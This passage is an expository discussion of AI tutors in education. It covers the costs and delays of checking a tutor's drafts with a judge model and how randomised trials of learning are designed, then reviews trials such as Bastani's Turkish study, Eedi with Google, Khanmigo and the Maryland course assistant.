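For a small course, checks usually cost less than training. One of Pisan's test runs cost less than a dollar, or at most about 4 cents a turn, including the tutor's replies and the stronger model's review. A TutorRL training run costs $400, which would pay for at least 10,000 such turns. But at 4 cents each, the Duck's 10 million messages would cost $400,000, so a trained model that is cheaper to run could save money at that scale.

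Training adds no delay, but a judge must check the whole draft before the student sees any of it. If a draft takes four seconds and the judge takes one, the student waits five seconds, or at least nine if the tutor has to revise. Pisan limits the delay by judging only risky drafts.

A teacher can change a run-time limit much more easily than a trained habit. In CodeHelp, a teacher who wants students to add up a list with a loop can ban the `sum()` function for the class. The instructor's setting in Pisan's system is just as quick to change. Changing a trained habit takes new examples or rewards and another training run, unless the developer has already trained the model to follow different limits. The developer can also keep the code that sets the limit when switching to a new model, although the whole system needs testing again.

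Students who ask in good faith benefit most from a combination of a trained tutor and a judge that checks its drafts, because rejecting a bad hint doesn't produce a good one. The judge might, for example, catch 80% of drafts that exceed the limit on help and wrongly reject 5% of acceptable ones.

| Drafts above the ceiling | Excessive replies that reach the student | Drafts sent back for revision |
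|---|---|---|
| 20%, before training | 4% | 20% |
| 5%, after training | 1% | 9% |

These figures are made up and assume that every revision succeeds. Better drafts reduce both excessive help and waiting, but more than half of the revisions after training are false alarms. Further training of the tutor can't remove those, so the developer also has to improve the judge.

A sensible starting point is a capable model, a clear prompt and a ceiling set in code, with a judge added if tests show that the model exceeds the ceiling. If the judge often rejects drafts, each rejected draft and its revision can be used as a pair for preference optimisation. A teacher should check the pairs first, because training on the judge's false alarms would teach the tutor to withhold good hints.

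## Testing whether students learn more

The checks described so far measure the tutor's replies or a simulated student's answers. To find out whether people learn more, a developer has to run a trial with people and test them later without the tutor.

### A trial that changes only the help

Suppose a school wants to know whether graduated help teaches students to expand brackets better than full solutions do. Every student gets the same exercises, the same amount of time and a chatbot built on the same model. A computer randomly assigns each student either a chatbot that works up a help ladder or one that solves the equation on request. A week later, all of them try to solve 4(y − 3) = 6 + y on paper. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the two groups' results that is too large to be luck is probably due to the kind of help they got.

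Changing any part of this plan changes what the result means. If students keep the chatbot during the test, their scores partly reflect the chatbot's ability at algebra. If one group has a chatbot and the other a textbook, the trial measures every effect of having a chatbot, including the effects of instant replies and novelty. If the researchers leave out students who never opened the chatbot, they compare the keener students in one group with everyone in the other. The researchers should therefore count all students in their assigned groups.

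Researchers usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of one group} - \text{mean of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the groups average 63 and 60 and the standard deviation is 20, $d$ is 0.15. An effect of that size would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

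$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

students. That is 100 for an effect of 0.4 but about 710 for an effect of 0.15. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more, because classmates share a teacher.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proof, in which 153 students got an AI support system either early or late, at random. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. But on a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52, a difference that could easily be chance. Judged by homework alone, the system would have seemed to improve learning. With about 76 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an exam effect of at least about 0.46 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

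### What weaker designs can show

Students usually improve with or without a tutor, so comparing their scores before and after they use one shows little about how much it helped. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which undergraduates studied a topic with or without AI. The scores of those without it rose from 30.6% to 56.3%, and AI access added another 7.2 points. Someone looking only at the AI group's scores before and after would have credited AI with the whole rise, although about four-fifths of it would have happened anyway. The students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but they still had an advantage a week later.

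Comparing heavy users with light users can also mislead. In 2025–26, a school district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle-school students Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor that helps step by step. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an evaluation by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. Students who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. They may have scored higher simply because they were more motivated. Half the students reached that level of use, which is unusual for school software, though only 6% used the site for half an hour a week.

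Large sets of records can add to what trials find by showing what students do when no researcher has told them to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that differ in how easily a chatbot can solve them, and students who worked with and without supervision. This method assumes that, apart from chatbot use, nothing changed differently for the problems a chatbot can solve than for the others. A randomised trial doesn't need that assumption.

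Randomly assigned groups can also stop being comparable if many students drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares an AI tutor with students' usual revision for the GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at 16. The tutor group scored 0.33 SD higher, but only 644 of the 929 students who started took the final test. The dropout rate was 33% in the control group and 28% in the tutor group. If the students who left one group were weaker than those who left the other, the tutor did not cause all of the difference in scores.

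*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit of 39 statistical summaries of research on AI in education. All of them were positive, but the auditors found serious flaws in the research. Averaging many studies doesn't fix their flaws, so a developer will learn more from a few well-designed trials than from a pooled average.

### A chatbot with limits and one without

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in *PNAS*, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which compared a guarded chatbot, an unguarded one and no chatbot among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 in about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

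In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, and students practised with whatever help their group had, then took an exam without any. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints and had instructions not to reveal the answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with textbooks and notes | Exam score compared with textbooks and notes |
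|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative. If the textbook group had averaged 50 marks on the exam, a 17% loss would have left the GPT Base group with 41.5.

The guarded version removed the loss but didn't raise exam scores. Students using it did more than twice as well in practice as students with textbooks, but they lost almost all of that advantage when the chatbot was taken away. A developer who measured only practice would have judged both chatbots successful. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less.

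The chatbots differed in more than the limit on answers. For every problem, GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them. GPT Base had neither, and its answers were right only about half the time. Some of its students' losses could therefore have come from studying wrong solutions. Bastani and colleagues blame over-reliance, and students' frequent requests for the answer support that explanation. But to measure the effect of withholding answers, they would have needed another chatbot with the same solutions and notes but no limit.

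It is also unclear why the guarded version produced no gain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answer. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show whether hints would have helped students remember the method a month later.

### Help that starts after a mistake

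Oreopoulos and colleagues came closer to isolating the tutor's effect. They built NUMI, a mathematics practice site with short videos, instant feedback and worked solutions. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for one class period. A randomly chosen half of them also had an AI tutor beside each exercise. The tutor guided them through mistakes without giving direct answers. Both groups therefore had the same site, exercises and lesson time.

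The researchers also varied what students had to do before moving on. In the mastery version, students had to watch at least a minute of video and answer three questions in a row correctly. A student who got one answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next question. In the other version, students could move on after attempting one question.

The AI tutor slowed students down. On the first exercise, they completed about one fewer question and spent 1.64 minutes longer on a question. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer. Both benefits were larger in the mastery version.

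About a week later, students took a short test with no tutor. In the mastery version, students who'd had the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the exercise that most of them had practised first. They had no advantage on the matching exercise from a topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutoring caused the gain. The gain is small, but it is about as large as the gain from practising the exercise at all.

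The result is only marginally significant, and it is the most encouraging of several comparisons, so it may be partly luck. The test also had only one question for each type of exercise. The mastery rule on its own raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right by 28.7 percentage points but produced no clear gain on the later test, so better practice scores don't necessarily mean that students learned more.

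#### Google's trials with Eedi

Eedi, a British company that runs a mathematics practice platform, has tested tutors in two trials with Google. In the 2025 trial, 165 pupils at five secondary schools sometimes got a text chat after a wrong answer. The trial randomly assigned either an expert tutor to write the messages or LearnLM to draft them, with an expert checking each draft before sending it. The experts approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. On new problems in the next topic, pupils got 66.2% right after chats drafted by LearnLM and 60.7% after chats written by humans.

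This trial shows that a model trained for tutoring can match an expert who checks its work. It provides little evidence about graduated help, because both kinds of chat guided the pupil towards the answer.

The second trial was seven times larger. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that 1,179 pupils at ten schools practised for about half an hour a week between April and July. Each pupil got the same kind of help after every mistake: the platform's standard remediation, a chat with a human expert, a supervised AI chat, or an AI chat that also drew on a summary of the pupil's past mistakes and habits.

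Pupils in all three chat groups answered 56–58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after standard remediation. The summary of past mistakes made little difference. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks this is because the AI could already identify the pupil's misunderstanding from a wrong answer.

The advantage disappeared on Star Maths, a broad standardised test. Among the 916 pupils who took it before and after the trial, those with AI tutoring did about as well as those with standard remediation, and those with human tutors did slightly worse. Pupils who stopped to talk after every mistake covered less material. The ten weekly sessions also totalled only five or six hours, and much of the test was probably on other topics.

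Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without one, while tutored boys did worse. The researchers call this finding tentative, and suggest that some boys may see a chat after every mistake as a sign of failure. If so, a tutor that lets small mistakes pass might suit those boys better, an approach that earlier experiments with hints also support.

#### Other comparisons

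Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported one of the largest gains, in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. Over two weeks, each student took one lesson in a well-run active-learning class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. On tests taken immediately afterwards, students gained more than twice as much from the AI lesson, and most spent less time on it. The tutor had step-by-step solutions to each problem and instructions to reveal one step at a time. But it also let students work alone at their own pace, and the trial compared complete lessons, so it can't show how much the staged steps contributed.

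Help written in advance can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. ChatGPT's hints produced a gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no hints. The gain was also larger than with human hints, but that difference could be due to chance. Northcutt and colleagues likewise found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Their tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but never the questions on the second, so they couldn't teach the answers to it.

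AI can also encourage graduated help indirectly, by suggesting replies to human tutors while they teach. In a trial reported in 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested one such tool, Tutor CoPilot, with 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. These results fit the idea that staged help works, but the suggestions may also have improved tutors' explanations, and the test came at the end of the lesson, so it didn't measure what students remembered later.

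### When students don't use the tutor

All the Eedi chats opened automatically after a mistake. Many school tutors wait for the student to ask, and most students don't.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo responds with hints and questions instead of answers. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included practice software without a conversational AI.

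Students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD a year in mathematics, and about 0.08 SD in the second year. The researchers estimate that a student who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 SD. The gain is cheap, at roughly $15 per student per year, but earlier research on Khan Academy predicts about the same gain from practice without Khanmigo.

The tutor may have added so little because students made little use of it, judging by records from the second year. Although 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one- or two-word answers and clicks on suggested prompts.

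No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't separate their effects. Khan Academy interprets the 0.14 as the benefit of using both together rather than other software. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about how hints affect students who read them. It is still strong evidence that offering hints isn't enough.

Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo's design. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the tutor now opens automatically after a wrong answer. If a student asks for help before trying the problem, it offers little more than a hint and encouragement. The company also plans to let a correct second attempt with Khanmigo's help count towards finishing an exercise. This would give students a reason to use the tutor, but it would also reward them for getting an answer out of it, so they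 should still have to solve some problems without help to finish the exercise.

Students often use AI tutors very little. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that human support increased engagement with an AI tutor. But Oreopoulos and Low note that in related work by Robinson's group, human encouragement raised use of a reading platform without raising achievement.

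Guidance on how to use an AI assistant may matter more than encouragement to use it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students in Chile an AI assistant for their course. Encouraging them to use it didn't improve their midterm results, but guidance on using it as a tutor improved their final exam results.

#### The Maryland trial

In a trial at the University of Maryland, an AI tutor appears to have done serious harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates. In courses taught both by instructors with the assistant and by instructors without it, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all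 the courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which is only marginally significant. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

The trial provides almost no evidence about graduated help. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the assistant gave direct answers by default, and that only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

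Bartanen also doubts that the assistant caused the losses, because only about 15% of the students who could use it ever did, and 40% of those used it once. If the whole effect came through users, each would have had to lose

$$\frac{0.37}{0.15} \approx 2.5$$

standard deviations, enough to take a typical student down to the bottom 1% of the class. A few sessions with a chatbot can't plausibly do that.

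The assistant might have affected other students, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders in one group could also produce a large difference. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Provost Jennifer King Rice told Inside Higher Ed the university doesn't "have clear findings from the study". The university has delayed a wider launch.

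### Changing the next problem instead of the reply

The trial with the clearest gain on a later exam varied how problems were chosen, not how the tutor replied. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months in 2025. Everyone had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

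The algorithm estimates how well the student performed at the start of a topic, how fast they learn and how good they could become. A language model counts how many serious attempts the student needed and judges whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. A right-or-wrong record wouldn't work, since beginners rarely write correct code on the first attempt. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible estimates, simulates many possible sequences of problems, and assigns the first problem from the best sequence. After each problem it updates the estimates and plans again.

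Among the 770 students analysed, those given the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than the other group on a written exam with no devices. The difference was 0.215 SD among beginners and almost zero among students who already knew some Python. The study began with 1,047 students, and the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a programme that wasn't comparable. Losses were similar in both groups.

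Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems. Those given problems in the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts, and their conversations with the chatbot were more productive. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains nearly all of the gain. That may be right, but they didn't assign engagement at random, so students who persisted longer could also have differed in other ways.

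They also say that the gain equals as much as six to nine months of schooling, because students in high-performing countries gain 0.20–0.30 SD a year on a general skills benchmark. That comparison is unconvincing because the exam tested Python that the course had just taught, rather than general skills. It's also hard to believe that reordering the problems in a five-month course added more than five months of schooling.

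Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial, also worked on this one. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she explains that students in the earlier work asked for help too early and undermined their own productive struggle. Choosing problems that a student can nearly solve reduces the need for help without restricting the help available. A developer can also restrict help, but this trial supports only the choice of problems.

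### How the trials compare

The last column of the table shows whether each trial separates staged help from everything else.

| Trial | Students | What differed | Main result | Does it isolate staged help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000, four sessions | Guarded chatbot, plain chatbot or none | Exam 17% lower with the plain chatbot, no clear change with the guarded one | Partly, because the guarded chatbot also had solutions and teachers' notes |
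| Kestin and colleagues | 194, two lessons | AI lesson or active class | Gain more than doubled on an immediate test | No |
| Google and Eedi, 2025 | 165 | AI drafts checked by a human, or a human tutor | 66.2% against 60.7% on the next topic | No, both gave staged help |
| Google and Eedi, 2026 | 1,179, ten weeks | AI or human chats, or standard remediation | Better follow-up answers, no gain on a broad test | Partly, because chats also took longer |
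| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000, one session | Same site with or without a guarded tutor | About 3 points higher a week later in the mastery version | Closest, but it had no unguarded tutor |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 schools, two years | Khan Academy with Khanmigo, or usual remedial work | 0.06–0.08 SD a year | No |
| Tutor CoPilot | About 1,800 | Human tutors with or without AI suggestions | 4 points more topic mastery | No |
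| Chung and colleagues | 770, five months | Adaptive or fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD on the exam | No, everyone had the same chatbot |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379, one term | Access to a course assistant or none | Grades 0.29–0.37 SD lower | No, it mostly gave direct answers |
| Goblins | 6,000, one year | Heavy or light use, not random | 0.11 SD higher for heavy users | No |

None of these trials compares a chatbot that gives help in stages with one that gives the solution when both use the same model, information and exercises. The trials also don't compare different sequences of help or test whether gradually withdrawing help improves learning. The evidence that full answers can harm learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular way of limiting help improves it.

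#### Older tutors as a yardstick

The effects of the newer tutors look small compared with those of older tutoring software. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review compared several kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. Software that gave feedback and hints on each step had an average effect size of 0.76, almost the same as human tutors at 0.79. Software that responded only to the final answer averaged 0.31. The difference supports helping students with individual steps, although the figures come from different studies with different subjects and students.

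The type of test explains much of the gap. In a 2016 review of 50 evaluations, James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found an average effect of 0.73 when the test matched what the software taught, but only 0.13 on standardised tests. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of mathematics practice software at 0.05–0.20 in field experiments, so the gains with Khanmigo are normal for a school trial. Developers are unlikely to see an effect of 0.76 on a state exam, and they may mislead schools if they report that figure from a test of the tutored exercises.

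Stanford researchers reviewed the wider evidence twice in 2026. In the earlier review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence, none of them about students in American schools. AI usually improved students' work while they had it, but the effects were mixed once they no longer did. Tools that guided reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. By November, Stanford SCALE's review, also titled *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence, including five new studies of students in American schools. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently.

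#### Tutors trained by reinforcement learning

None of these trials tested a tutor that learned to reply by teaching simulated students, as TutorRL and EDUARDO did. LearnLM comes closest, but its rewards came from human raters. In the Taipei trial, the learning algorithm chose problems but didn't write replies. Cordillera learned from real students, but it only chose between replies that people had written.

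Because EDUARDO's weights are public, a school could test this directly by randomly giving students either EDUARDO or the Qwen model it was trained from, with the same detailed tutoring prompt, exercises and help ceiling, and setting a paper test a week later. Training improved the model's tutoring scores only modestly when both versions had a good prompt, so any effect on learning may well be small. To detect an effect of 0.10, the trial would need about 1,600 students in each group, but the NUMI experiment reached a similar scale in a week of ordinary lessons.
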